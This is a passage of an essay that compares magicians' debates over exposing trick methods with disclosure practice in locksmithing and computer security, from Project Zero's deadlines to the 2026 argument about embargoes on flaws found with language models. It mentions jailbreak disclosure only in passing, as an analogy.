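Many magicians today would agree with Devant that inventors may reveal their own tricks. Most of the magicians Rappert and Kuhn asked about exposure thought it acceptable to reveal a method they had invented, but not someone else's. The Magic Circle's list of approved circumstances still has no exception for inventors.

### Money, publicity and good causes

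Magicians have argued about exposure for decades, but Rappert and Kuhn's study is believed to be the first detailed one, according to The Guardian's *Now you see it* (2024). The University of Plymouth, where Kuhn works, reports that the magicians in the study accepted revealing the methods of inventors who have died. They thought it was fine to share secrets for payment, but wrong to reveal a trick just to get noticed. They were more accepting of exposure that improved people's wellbeing, helped scientific research or protected the public from fraud.

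The magicians' answer about dead inventors suggests that they were thinking mainly of the inventor's rights. The Circle's old rule, which it used against Devant, was meant partly to protect performers' livelihoods. If the magicians in the study had cared most about livelihoods, the inventor's death should have made little difference, because living performers may still earn money from a dead inventor's trick.

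One possible reason to accept exposure for money but not for attention is that a price limits who learns the secret. The Magic Circle lets its members post lessons online if there is a paywall, or if viewers first have to show that they know some magic. Someone who pays £20 for a lesson probably wants to perform the trick. But when a television company pays a magician to explain a trick, viewers learn the method without paying.

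Money and publicity can also be hard to separate. Alex Stone, an American writer and amateur magician, published an exposé in *Harper's*, and his local magic chapter threw him out. He then revealed more methods in a book, *Fooling Houdini*. Scientific American's *How to fool Houdini-and avoid fooling yourself* reports that the code of silence intimidated him at first, but he came to doubt that exposure spoils the mystery. A magazine article brings its author both a fee and an audience, so Stone could say he was selling his knowledge, while his critics said he was showing off.

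Under the Circle's narrow exception for research, members may publish secrets in specialist books and papers, but may otherwise share them only with the people conducting a study or with students who need them, and not in public-facing settings. These limits are awkward for psychologists, who normally have to describe an experiment fully enough for others to repeat it. *What Can Conjuring Tell Us About Cognition?* (2024) treats secrecy as a problem for experimenters and recommends ways to deal with it.

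Revealing methods for therapy needs the Council's approval case by case. Breathe Magic, which already has approval, teaches tricks to children with weakness on one side of the body so that they exercise their hands. The treatment requires teaching the children the methods, but not publishing them.

The magicians in the study thought it less acceptable to expose tricks from children's magic sets than tricks from specialist shops for adults. This is hard to explain, because the sets contain the cheapest and best-known secrets in magic. Perhaps the magicians wanted to leave children a few secrets to fool their parents with. The University of Exeter describes the second group only as tricks from "public shops", which would be a different comparison, so it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from this result.

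The universities' summaries give the direction of each result but not its size or the number of magicians who took part. They show which reasons magicians find persuasive, but not how strongly they hold them or what they would do if a television producer asked them to reveal a method. Kuhn was also not a neutral observer, having already written a 2022 article for VANISH subtitled "The Problem with Exposure Rules".

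In Kuhn's view, the magicians were torn between protecting their secrets, letting newcomers into the art and rewarding individual inventors. Some have decided which of these matters most. The magician who writes One Ahead read a list of the ways "genuine" magicians should learn, mostly through clubs, lectures and mentors, and concluded that attracting people from a broad range of backgrounds mattered far more than protecting the secret of a coin vanish.

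### A hundred magicians in London

In 2023 Rappert ran four discussion groups, with more than a hundred people in all, at The Session, a magic convention in London. They talked about exposure during a performance, when a magician says or shows something that hints at the method. He gave them real routines to argue about.

In one routine by the American magician Slydini, a volunteer sits on a chair and watches paper balls vanish, while everyone else sees Slydini throw them over the volunteer's head. Some participants accepted this because the routine makes no sense unless the audience sees the misdirection. They were less happy with the Canadian magician Dai Vernon, who mentioned misdirection during his cups-and-balls routine when he didn't need to. Others forgave Vernon because he went on to produce much larger balls, which the method he had disclosed could not explain.

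The groups were unanimous about the Anniversary Waltz, a trick in which two chosen cards seem to fuse into one double-faced card, which the performer gives the spectators to keep. A suspicious spectator could learn something from the card, but the participants thought the card followed naturally from the trick's story.

Participants disagreed about Out of This World, a trick in which a spectator seems to separate the red cards from the black without seeing their faces. One would share the method because it doesn't use sleight of hand, a skill that is hard won and "should not be, you know, served up". The next speaker would keep it secret because many other tricks use the same method.

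Participants could also draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Palming, or hiding an object in the hand, is useful in many tricks. Mentioning it can therefore seem harmless, because the word reveals little about any one trick, or dangerous, because a spectator who watches for it may catch many performers. Similarly, revealing an easy method might encourage beginners or convince the audience that magic takes no skill. A jailbreak that works on many AI models presents the same difficulty, because more attackers could use it and more developers need to know about it.

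Only one person in the four groups suggested anything like deferring to the rules of a magic society. The others judged exposure for themselves, which Rappert attributes partly to magic's lack of formal training and accreditation. They argued more often about the effects of an exposure than about the performer's intentions, and those who disapproved tended to hedge. One said, "I am not so happy about that, from a feeling".

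These magicians were relaxed about hints dropped during a show, but some might still want to expel a colleague who posted full explanations on YouTube. They were also speaking in front of other magicians and may have felt uncomfortable sounding strict. Still, if magicians rarely consult the written rules when deciding what to reveal, a society can't prevent many exposures just by rewording those rules.

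### Exposing frauds

The oldest exception dates from 1584, more than three centuries before the Magic Circle was founded. Reginald Scot, an Englishman who thought the persecution of supposed witches irrational, immoral and un-Christian, published *The Discoverie of Witchcraft* that year. He explained how conjurors did their tricks to show that a person could seem to work wonders without the devil's help. According to *Conjuring cognition*, a review of the use of magic in education, Scot's book was the first in English to reveal the secrets behind several tricks. Magicians now honour it as their first magic book, and it features in the decorations at the Magic Circle's headquarters.

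While president of the Society of American Magicians, Harry Houdini made it his mission to expose spiritualists who charged grieving families for messages from the dead. Webb (2026) notes in *Houdini's Halloween Legacy* that Houdini remained open to the possibility of life after death. He and his wife Bess agreed on a secret code, so that if he died first she could test any medium who claimed to have reached him. Although he exposed the mediums' secrets, he had to keep the code hidden because any fraud who knew it could have passed the test.

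Later magicians continued the campaign. James Randi used tricks to expose people who said they could bend metal with their minds, and Derren Brown described some of the trickery behind psychic readings.

The Magic Circle approves of exposing fraudulent mediums, and members don't have to apply first. A member may expose a gambling scam in the public interest only if the Council agrees and the member doesn't call the methods "tricks". The Circle also asks whether the member could show that something is a scam without revealing the secret. It may be more cautious about gambling scams because card cheats and card magicians use many of the same sleights. The joint code of the American societies has no exception for fraud, so a member who exposed a medium would have to argue that the code was not meant to stop this kind of exposure.

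The Circle's question about gambling is also worth asking about mediums. *Conjuring cognition* describes an experiment in which a magician performed seemingly psychic feats for students. The researchers had told some students that they would see a genuine psychic, others that the performer might be a magician, and the rest that he was a magician. About a third of the last group still decided that he was psychic.

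A warning without an explanation therefore left many students unconvinced. Houdini might have taken this as a reason to reveal the method too. But the researchers concluded that people with strong paranormal beliefs tend to ignore evidence against those beliefs. If so, a full explanation might not persuade them either. The experiment did not compare a warning with an explanation, so it can't show how much revealing the method would help.

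The magician whose pub talk first interested Rappert in conjuring warned people without giving away his secrets. He told the audience that a member of the Magic Circle had come to make sure he did not reveal too much, though Rappert later wondered whether that was part of the act. The magician himself said that his first set of explanations was false. The audience probably still learned from them to doubt anyone who bends spoons for money, but could not have learned to recognise the real method when a swindler used it.

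### Penn and Teller's transparent cups

Penn and Teller perform the cups and balls with transparent cups, announcing that they are breaking the rules of magic and explaining the moves as they make them. The routine is entertainment rather than protection against fraud, but it is also disclosure, because a patient viewer with a recording could learn a good deal from it.

Their defenders can say that the explanation is itself the performance. The hands move so fast that many viewers still lose track of the balls and come away admiring a skill that ordinary cups would have hidden. Many of the magicians in Rappert and Kuhn's study thought exposure could make a show more enjoyable. Some said it was perfectly fine to reveal even a closely guarded secret during a trick that relies on a different method. The Magic Circle allows something similar in sucker tricks, which let the audience think they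 have caught the magician out and then prove them wrong.

Penn and Teller's routine is harder to defend than a sucker trick because much of what they show is true. No one owns the cups and balls, so they are also giving away moves other performers rely on. Teller is much more protective of *Shadows*, his own piece, as his lawsuit against Dogge showed. By the standard magicians applied in the study, he would have a better right to reveal *Shadows* than the cups and balls.

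Other magicians may tolerate the routine partly because the cups and balls is so old and so widely published that they think they have little left to lose. They may also tolerate it because Penn and Teller perform it well. A clumsy amateur who used the same cups would reveal just as much and give the audience less in return. *Four Uses of Exposure*, on the magic blog The Jerx, takes this view of exposure in general. It defends letting people in on some secrets when that makes the magic stronger, but not explaining tricks crudely on YouTube.

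Whether a magician's explanation is a story or a disclosure can also depend on facts the audience never learns. The Jerx's *An Exposure Koan* describes a hypothetical magician who photographs a shuffled deck, has someone choose a card and return it, and photographs the deck again after more shuffling. He says that an app on his phone will compare the pictures and find the card. Such an app exists, and if he is using it, he has told the audience exactly how the trick works. If he is really using a marked deck, the app is just a story, though the spectators see and hear the same thing.

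### Four questions and a hard case

When magicians judge whether revealing a secret is justified, they tend to ask whose method it is, how many other tricks depend on it, what audiences already know, and whom the secret protects, but they disagree about the answers.

Suppose a medium charges widows £200 for a sitting and answers questions they have sealed in envelopes. A magician recognises the method. Its inventor died long ago, so most of the magicians in Rappert and Kuhn's study would not object on his behalf. But dozens of honest mentalists, who perform mind-reading as entertainment, use the same method and would lose something if a newspaper published it.

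The magician might be wrong to assume that everyone already suspects the envelopes. Rappert warns that magicians often deceive themselves about what audiences know, and the widows who keep paying evidently don't suspect enough to stop. Confirming a vague suspicion may also harm the mentalists more than repeating something everyone is sure of.

Another consideration is whom the secret protects. *Control and Care*, a chapter of Rappert's *Performing Deception*, opens with a remark by the magician Michael Weber: "We don't keep secrets from the audience, we keep secrets for the audience." This makes sense in a theatre, where people have paid to be fooled. But in a medium's parlour, the secret protects the medium, who is taking the money, and under the Circle's rule a magician could reveal it even though mentalists would suffer.

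She could still choose how much to reveal and to whom. She might open a sealed envelope in front of the widows without explaining how, or explain the method privately to their families. If that failed, she could go to the newspaper. The mentalists might reasonably be annoyed, but they could change their acts, while the widows might not get their money back.

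## What happened when methods were exposed anyway?

A magician who exposes a fraudulent medium can say she is protecting someone, but most of the biggest exposures of the past century had commercial motives. Companies with no obligation to magicians paid for some of them, a few magicians broke the rule, and audience members worked out other methods themselves. Shaming and expulsion have little effect on anyone but the magicians.

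### A tobacco company and a museum

In 1933 the R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company advertised Camel cigarettes with the slogan "It's fun to be fooled... it's more fun to know". According to Sherlock, the advertisements ran in full colour in more than 1,200 American newspapers for eight months. They pictured illusions and explained how the tricks worked.

Magicians had no leverage over Reynolds. The company had never joined their organizations, so they could not expel it, and unlike the firm that copied Walter Blaney's illusion, it did not depend on magicians for sales.

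Horace Goldin, whose sawing illusion appeared in the campaign, sued Reynolds for unfair competition. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in 1938. It called Goldin's own patent a "clear and detailed exposé" of the secret and noted that anyone could lawfully obtain a copy.

Under the ruling, a secret is lost once people can look it up. Goldin evidently thought he still had something to lose, although his patent had been public for ten years when the advertisements appeared. A jailbreak can similarly sit in an obscure research paper until someone posts it where attackers will see it.

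Magicians had more influence over a museum in Appleton, Wisconsin, where Houdini once lived. In 2003 the local historical society announced "A.K.A. Houdini", an exhibition that would let visitors learn some of his secrets and try them. Frank Dailey, a former president of the Society of American Magicians, resigned from the museum's honorary board in protest, and David Copperfield campaigned against the exhibition.

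The museum replied that the exhibition revealed only what people could already find in books or on the internet, and that visitors would appreciate magic more for knowing the secrets. Its representatives also defended the exhibition by comparing it with a television series that had already exposed many illusions.

The protests did not stop the exhibition, but in December 2004 the historical society suspended its Houdini centre's membership programme because of money problems, which it attributed to low patronage. Appleton hosted well-known magic conventions, so magicians may have hurt the centre by staying away. However, Sherlock's account does not show that a boycott contributed to the low patronage.

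### The Masked Magician

In Fox's television series *Breaking the Magician's Code*, a silent man in a mask performed famous illusions and then showed how he had done them. The first special, in November 1997, drew 24.2 million viewers, which Sherlock reports was a record for a Fox special.

Fox had money and a huge audience, but it needed someone who knew the methods. Several magicians turned the job down. Val Valentino, who had performed in big Las Vegas shows, hesitated and then accepted, on condition that he would reveal only older illusions. Fox needed only one magician, so it could make the show even though the norm against exposure had deterred most of the people it approached.

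The mask protected Valentino from his colleagues until he took it off in the last of the four original specials, in October 1998. Magicians blacklisted him, he received threats, and the Magic Castle revoked his membership. He then performed to full houses in Brazil as "Mister M". In 2008 he put the mask back on for thirteen more episodes and also worked as a producer.

American magicians could make Valentino's life unpleasant, but they could not stop Brazilians from buying tickets. By 2008 they also had little left to threaten him with. Once a society has expelled someone, it can't expel him again, so he has little reason not to sell the rest of his secrets. This is a weakness of relying mainly on expulsion. A member who might still be readmitted has a reason to stop after the first offence.

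According to Vanishing Inc.'s *Magic Tricks Revealed*, Valentino said he wanted to force magicians to drop stage illusions they had been performing for decades. David Devant had made a similar argument sixty years earlier about tricks he had invented himself, whereas Valentino exposed illusions that other people had paid for. Kevin and Cindy Spencer, a touring couple, dropped two illusions that had cost them up to $50,000 each, and they sued him.

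Andre Kole also went to court to stop Fox from revealing his "Table of Death", but failed. He said he had licensed the illusion to seven of the world's top ten magicians and put his losses at more than $500,000. His lawyer admitted that the trade had always relied on handshake agreements.

The Spencers and Kole provide the most concrete evidence that exposure costs performers money, but they were suing and so had an interest in a large estimate. Other magicians complained that Valentino's explanations were wrong. Mark Wilson, who had presented a children's magic programme in the 1960s, said that several of the methods were dangerous and that magicians did not generally use them. If so, some viewers learned to look for the wrong method, and magicians who used a different one still had their secret, although audiences might not have believed it.

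### A method described in court

In 2013 a British tourist named Gavin Cox fell while taking part in a David Copperfield illusion at the MGM Grand in Las Vegas. The illusion made volunteers seem to vanish from the stage and reappear at the back of the theatre. Cox sued, and Copperfield's side asked the judge to close the courtroom while witnesses discussed the method. The judge refused, and in April 2018 Copperfield's executive producer, Chris Kenner, had to describe the volunteers' route in open court. The jury found Copperfield negligent but not financially responsible for the injuries.

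Nobody in this case volunteered the secret. Copperfield's staff sign strict promises of secrecy, but a private contract does not excuse a witness from answering questions in court. The jury also needed to know the method, because the illusion hurried members of the public along a route they had never seen, and jurors could not decide whether the route was safe without finding out where it went. A magician who knew the method might have spotted the danger earlier, but would have had to break the norm against exposure to warn the public.

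### Spectators who work it out

In the late 1870s, the French magician Joseph Buatier de Kolta was performing a trick in Paris in which tissue-paper flowers poured out of an empty paper cone. One night a breeze from the wings blew several of them off the stage. A magician in the audience picked one up and hurried out of the theatre with it, because the ingenious way de Kolta made each flower was an important part of the method. Sherlock reports that for the next hundred years, anyone could buy de Kolta flowers at a magic shop for a few dollars.

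Spectators with no training can also work out methods just by watching. An American magician and a team of psychologists showed people a video of a floating card. Of the viewers, 43% had a guess about the method, and nearly all of those who guessed correctly said thread. When Kuhn and colleagues asked magicians which methods the public knows about, the magicians underestimated public knowledge of only a few, including invisible thread.

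A spectator who works out a trick has not broken a promise, and magicians have no standing to punish him. This mattered less when he could tell only his friends. Now he can pause a recording, replay it, and post an explanation for millions of people. When the card magician Shin Lim competed in the thirteenth season of *America's Got Talent*, which he won, YouTube videos exposed every one of his performances within 24 hours of its airing, according to Vanishing Inc. Some channels profit from such videos.

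We don't know how many of these video-makers are really spectators. Lim uses specially made props, and another magician who owned the same prop could recognise it and explain the trick under a false name.

Many viewers were disappointed that some of Lim's methods were so simple, and commented that "magic is stupid" or something similar. Vanishing Inc. sells tricks to magicians, so it has an interest in secrecy. The commenters also chose to look for the secret and cared enough to complain, so they may not be typical. Lim won the competition anyway. Perhaps most of his voters never saw the explanations, or saw them and still enjoyed the next act.

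### What magicians do afterwards

One response to exposure is to get rid of the trick, as the Spencers and Harry Kellar did. One season Kellar was using an expensive, beautifully made trick box, and a spectator let him know that he had seen how it worked. A friend recalled that after the show Kellar carried the box into the alley behind the theatre and smashed it with an axe. He then told his mechanic that they would build a new one "that no one will figure out".

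Kellar kept the effect and changed the method, which is the closest thing in magic to a software patch. Replacing a method can also improve the art, as Devant and Valentino claimed exposure would, because the new method may be better. But Sherlock points out that only wealthy magicians can afford this. A part-time performer who has saved up for one illusion may have to keep using it and hope nobody in the audience has seen the explanation.

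Audiences might be glad to see some illusions go. The team that tested the floating card also asked people what they liked least about magic shows. About a third said that magicians did old tricks, 16% disliked knowing how a trick was done, and 14% disliked *not* knowing. So exposing a tired illusion could benefit the audience even while it greatly harms its owner.

Other magicians carry on and rely on their presentation. Teller told Sherlock in 2010 that he didn't think "someone learning a magic secret is going to put anyone out of work". Sherlock was in the last of ten weeks spent researching how magicians could preserve their secrets, and was dismayed to find that he agreed. He concluded that exposure might be holding back new jobs in magic but did not seem to be destroying many existing ones. Teller's position is easier for a star to hold than for someone whose whole act is one illusion.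 It is also consistent with his lawsuit against Gerard Dogge two years later, because he sued over a performance.

*A magical experience or a puzzle* (von Stein, Wiseman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Penn and Teller trick built around the audience's choice of whether to learn the method. The audience watches as Teller is locked in a large wooden trunk. Penn then tells everyone they can close their eyes and experience an impossible escape, or keep them open and see how Teller gets out.

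An AI developer has no equivalent of a magician's showmanship. If a jailbreak becomes public, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, withdraw the model or accept the risk, but a good performance will not stop an attacker from using the jailbreak.

### Does knowing the method spoil the trick?

Magicians have a plausible theory of why exposure should harm audiences. *A timely tool to understand mind manipulation* (Kuhn and Tompkins, 2019) describes magic as a way of creating conflicts in the mind. A spectator sees a woman float but knows that she can't. If his pleasure comes from that conflict, it should end when he is shown the wires.

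Some evidence fits the theory. In *A balanced view of impossible aesthetics* (Bagienski and Kuhn, 2023), an audience watched a magician balance objects in more and more impossible arrangements. They rated their enjoyment, and how impossible the balancing seemed, at seven points during the live performance. Enjoyment rose with the impossibility but began to level off once people could see what was coming, even though the balancing continued to seem more impossible. Impossibility was evidently part of the appeal, and surprise may have been too.

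Being fooled also seems to make people more interested in a trick. In a 2021 experiment by Ozono and colleagues, summarised in *Seeing the impossible*, participants watched more than a hundred short videos of tricks and said whether they knew how each one worked. They were generally more surprised, interested and curious when a trick fooled them.

But an explanation doesn't always reduce enjoyment. *Too perfect to be good?* reports on spectators who watched a mind-reading trick and tried to explain it. Those who settled on a practical method that could have worked, such as a marked deck or a mirror, enjoyed the trick less. Those who thought the magician had used psychology enjoyed it more. A performer who can read people is more impressive than one who has bought a marked deck.

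Belief in a performer's skill can greatly increase people's interest in seeing more. The team behind the floating-card test showed people a video of a card routine and told half of them that only four magicians had the skill to perform it perfectly. Of that half, 85% wanted to see more of the performer's magic, compared with 33% of those who were told nothing about him. This may explain why Lim's viewers were so disappointed to learn from the videos that some of what they had taken for extraordinary skill was a clever prop.

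In all the studies that compare people who had an explanation for a trick with people who had none, low enjoyment could have led people to guess at an explanation, rather than the explanation lowering their enjoyment. A spectator who is bored by a trick may start looking for how it was done. The link between having an explanation and enjoying the trick less was also weak in *Magic for the mind's eye*.

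A better experiment would show everybody the same trick, explain it to a random half, and then ask both groups to rate a second performance. The floating-card team came close when they showed people a video in which a helicopter appeared from nowhere, then offered them a choice between seeing how it was done and watching another trick. Sixty per cent chose another trick and 40% chose the explanation. But the team, which included a magician, never showed anyone the method, so we don't know how many people would have regretted learning it.

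### Visitors who were shown the psychology

The best-known evidence in favour of revealing more is *Not Just a Trick* (Medeiros, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022), a survey of visitors to an exhibition that revealed the psychological mechanisms behind magic. Visitors rated the exhibition's effect on their interest in magic and appreciation of it, and described in their own words what they liked and disliked. The ratings showed statistically significant positive effects on several measures. Medeiros and colleagues concluded that an engaging exhibition can increase people's stated appreciation of magic, despite magicians' fear that it would spoil people's sense of wonder.

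This is encouraging for the museum in Appleton, which had predicted much the same. But people who visit an exhibition on the science of magic probably like explanations more than most. They also rated their own change, and may have rated it generously if they had enjoyed the visit. And learning why attention fails is different from learning how a particular trick is done, because someone who understands misdirection can still miss the moment when a coin changes hands.

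People also differ in what they want from a trick. Von Stein and colleagues asked 922 students at a Canadian university how far they agreed with statements such as "To me, magic tricks are puzzles to be solved". They expected some people to care about the effect and others about the method, but allowed that some might care about both, and many did. Students who were more interested in effects tended to be more interested in methods too (a modest correlation of 0.29). Interest in methods averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale, and interest in effects averaged 3.52.

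Students who cared more about methods also tended to dislike magic less. This counts against the idea that curiosity about secrets is a kind of hostility to magic. It does not show that satisfying the curiosity is harmless, because people can enjoy a crossword and still be annoyed when someone reads out the answers. The students were also mostly about twenty, and they received course credit for completing an online survey about their tastes.

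I think a full explanation probably spoils a trick for some people, especially if the method is disappointingly simple. There is much less evidence that it puts them off magic in general.

### How well do magicians know their audiences?

Magicians who say that exposure ruins magic usually rely on their experience of live audiences. Kuhn and colleagues tested how reliable that experience is by surveying 197 magicians, who had been performing for an average of 26.5 years, and 87 people who had never performed magic.

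The magicians mostly judged their shows by watching the audience's reactions, and rarely used questionnaires or focus groups. Watching the audience can show a performer that a joke has failed, but it's a poor way to measure the harm from exposure, because people who have lost interest in magic stay at home and those who know the secret may clap out of politeness.

The magicians were fairly good at predicting which methods the public had heard of. Their estimates differed significantly from the public's answers for only two of the fourteen methods in the survey, invisible thread and memorised cards. The non-magicians probably mistook memorised cards for counting cards in a casino. The survey did not check whether people who said they were familiar with a method understood it.

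The same magicians were much worse at predicting what would impress people. Kuhn and colleagues asked them to imagine a trick in which a spectator thinks of a number and the magician reads her mind. The versions ranged from choosing a number between 1 and 4 to choosing any number. The magicians expected audiences to be far more impressed as the range grew, since a lucky guess becomes less likely. But in an earlier experiment, non-magicians had watched videos of such a trick, and the range made hardly any difference to how impressed they were. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the spectators never thought the magician was guessing, so they didn't care about the odds.

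A second study, by Radoslaw Wincza and Kuhn, found similar mistakes. It compared the beliefs of more than 200 magicians with the reactions of more than 130 members of the public, according to the University of Plymouth. The magicians thought taking an active part in a trick would increase people's sense of wonder, but participants enjoyed it less and found it more confusing. Magicians also believed a trick is stronger when it happens in the spectator's hand, but spectators found it no more impossible or engaging.

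None of these tests asked magicians to predict the effects of exposure, so magicians might be right about those effects even if they are wrong about the rest. Kuhn, a critic of the exposure rules, also took part in much of the research described here, including the exhibition survey, so more results from people with no stake in the argument would be useful. Still, magicians' opinions on whether the public already knows a method deserve more weight than their opinions on how much the public would mind finding out.

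Exposure can cost performers money even if audiences wouldn't have minded it. The Spencers gave up two costly illusions because they expected people to recognise them. Kellar destroyed his box after one spectator hinted that he knew the secret, though the rest of the audience may not have noticed anything.

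## How does computer security decide when to publish a flaw?

Locksmiths were arguing about exposure half a century before the Magic Circle was founded. In 1851, an American locksmith, A. C. Hobbs, set out to pick the best English locks. He took sixteen days to pick one made by the firm of Bramah. Some people thought it reckless to discuss such weaknesses openly, and Hobbs and Dodd answered them in 1853 in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*.

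Hobbs and Dodd wrote that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and knew a good deal about lock-picking before locksmiths discussed it among themselves. Honest owners lacked this information. A recent exposure of how dealers adulterated London's milk had similarly worried timid readers, but the dealers already knew how to do it, and customers learned to be careful. Hobbs and Dodd also expected open discussion to stimulate inventors.

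Hobbs had new locks of his own to promote, so he stood to gain from doubts about his rivals' products. A Mr Smyth, defending the Bramah lock, replied that the one Hobbs had picked was forty years old and had iron sliders, whereas newer ones had steel. The change to steel helped people buying a new lock, but not those who still had an old one.

### Master keys

In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, showed how someone with the key to one door in a building, and access to its lock, could make the master key that opens every door. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003) describes the angry letters locksmiths sent him. Most of them said both that everyone already knew the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish, and a few added that it couldn't work.

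The first two of these complaints are compatible if "everyone" means every locksmith, although Blaze thought the complaints contradicted one another. Magicians similarly distinguish teaching from exposure. Darlington (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, recalled from his time as a locksmith that the trade taught the technique in its courses. At a convention in Las Vegas, he and his colleagues had worked out their hotel's master key from four or five ordinary keys. He meant to show that Blaze's discovery was old, but his story also suggests that the hotel's locks were not secure.

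The locksmiths had a better argument against publication than the ones in their letters. *Master Key Copying Revealed* (Sassaman, 2003) reports that the prevailing opinion in physical security was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. An office with little worth stealing may not need an expensive lock, but a newspaper story about master keys could frighten its owner into buying one. The owner of a large building also can't replace hundreds of locks overnight, so publication may leave the building more exposed for months.

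Blaze answered that locks resistant to the attack already existed but had sold poorly because customers did not know why they might want them. He had heard that the industry had known about the weakness for more than fifty years without warning anyone. Ending that silence might justify a few months of extra danger, but neither side produced figures on how many burglars used the method before or after Blaze published it.

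### Insiders, everybody, or the vendor first

People in computer security have had the same dispute, with three main positions. Some want to keep flaws among insiders, some want to publish them at once, and others want to first tell the vendor, the company or project that makes the software.

Hackers were among the strongest supporters of secrecy. From the late 1990s, a loose movement called antisec ("anti-security") opposed publishing flaws and exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Its supporters argued that security companies publicised flaws to scare people into buying firewalls and audits, and that published exploits gave attacks to people who could not have written their own. In 2009, a group using the antisec name broke into ImageShack, an image-hosting site, and replaced users' images with a manifesto against disclosure.

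The antisec hackers were right that a published exploit can help unskilled attackers, but their secrecy kept vendors from fixing the flaws. Some of the people who knew about those flaws wanted to break into computers, and the owners of those computers had no say in whether the flaws stayed secret.

Full disclosure means publishing everything about an attack immediately. From the late 1980s, researchers and worried users did this through email lists and online magazines such as Bugtraq. They could cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how the system works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* adds that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, so hiding it does not stop an attacker from finding it. One objection is that full disclosure gives attackers a head start while the vendor is still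 writing a fix.

Coordination avoids this by giving the vendor time to fix the flaw. In its early form, it also let the vendor choose the publication date, and a vendor that could postpone publication indefinitely had little reason to hurry. Google's researchers tried this for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that searches widely used products for flaws, reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

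Coordination worked better once researchers added a deadline. The vendor gets a private warning, but it knows the flaw will become public if it does nothing. Under its deadline policy, Google's Project Zero saw one vendor respond 40% faster and another double the frequency of its security updates. Google is reporting on its own policy, and vendors may hurry more for Google than for a student. Still, a deadline gives each side some of what it wanted, which is probably why coordinated disclosure became the usual practice.

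### One flaw, from report to advisory

Suppose the researcher who found a flaw in hospital scheduling software reports it privately to the vendor on 1 March. She describes the flaw, lists the steps to reproduce it, and gives the date she intends to publish, but nobody replies.

On 16 March she turns to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has acted as a go-between since 1988. Its staff find an engineer at the vendor who can deal with the report. They also learn that the flaw is in a calendar component that two other companies use. If one company published its fix early, attackers could study it and target the others' customers, so CERT/CC gives all three the report and gets them to agree on a date. By default, it has long published flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch is ready.

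The embargo now covers the researcher, CERT/CC and three companies. The companies' engineers reproduce the flaw and write a patch. The researcher tests the patch and finds a case it doesn't cover, so the engineers revise it. Someone requests a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everybody refer to the same flaw.

On 28 April the companies release their patches. In an advisory, each company lists the affected versions, explains how serious the flaw is, tells customers what to install, and credits the researcher. She waits until 28 May to post the full technical details.

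Some hospitals will still be vulnerable then. In *SoK* (2026), Lbath, Suri and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for software on ordinary company computers can take over six months to reach 90% of them. The embargo protects people only until the patch comes out. After that, they depend on their IT departments to install it.

### Project Zero's ninety days

Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, or up to 104 if they commit to releasing a patch within the extra 14 days. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days.

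Of the 1,927 reports that Project Zero made under these terms between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch.

In July 2025 the team also began to publicly announce the vendor, the affected product and the deadline within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) explains that when a chip maker fixes a driver, the phone's owner is still vulnerable until the phone maker passes on the update. An early notice alerts the phone maker that a flaw has been reported, without telling attackers where to look.

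Google Project Zero still used its 90-day deadline for fixes in November 2026. Its public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, shows how much repair times vary. The developers of FreeType, a font library, fixed one flaw on the day they heard about it. Oracle took 36 days to fix several flaws in its VirtualBox software, and Imagination took 101 days to fix one in a graphics product. On 3 November, six reports had passed the deadline without a fix, including four about Google's own Pixel phones.

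Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that it barely helps attackers in the short term. A serious attack usually combines several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build one from a single bug report could probably have found another way in. This argument depends on exploits being hard to develop. If a cheap AI agent can do much of the work, a published report becomes useful to many more people.

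### How often do two people find the same flaw?

An embargo is most useful if nobody else is likely to find the flaw while it lasts. In 2017 two groups tried to measure how likely it is that someone else will find the same flaw, and got very different answers.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in products such as web browsers and Android, and estimated that 15–20% were independently rediscovered within a year. For Android alone, the figure was about 20% within 90 days.

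The studies measured different things. People who keep flaws for their own use have reason to choose obscure ones, whereas many researchers search Android for flaws that earn bounties. Neither study could measure how many attackers found a flaw and told nobody.

The difference matters when choosing an embargo. If *r* is the chance that someone else finds the flaw on any given day, and it stays constant, the chance that the secret survives for *T* days is

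(1 − *r*)^*T*

At RAND's rate of rediscovery, a flaw has almost a 99% chance of staying secret through a 90-day embargo, compared with 80% at the Android rate. Either risk might be acceptable if the vendor needs the time. But if AI tools raised the chance of rediscovery to 10% a day, a number invented for illustration, the flaw would have a 48% chance of staying secret for a week and less than one chance in 10,000 for 90 days.

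### The April 2026 argument about embargoes

On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for open-source projects, wrote to the public mailing list oss-security about a deluge of reports from researchers using large language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find the same flaws and to stop handling them under embargo. He also worried that AI companies might train their models on what researchers typed, and that a model could later help a stranger find the same flaw.

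Several maintainers had already seen duplicate findings. In the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat reported that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaw within the embargo period. Greg KH (2026), who helps maintain the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was seeing duplicates within a few days, before developers could merge a fix.

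Willy Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer, went further and argued that embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed while the people who know about a flaw wait. He thought persistence mattered more than having the strongest model, since an attacker could run a small model several times. According to a message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a friendly person who finds the same flaw will send the maintainers a duplicate report, but a hostile one will attack while they are still keeping it secret.

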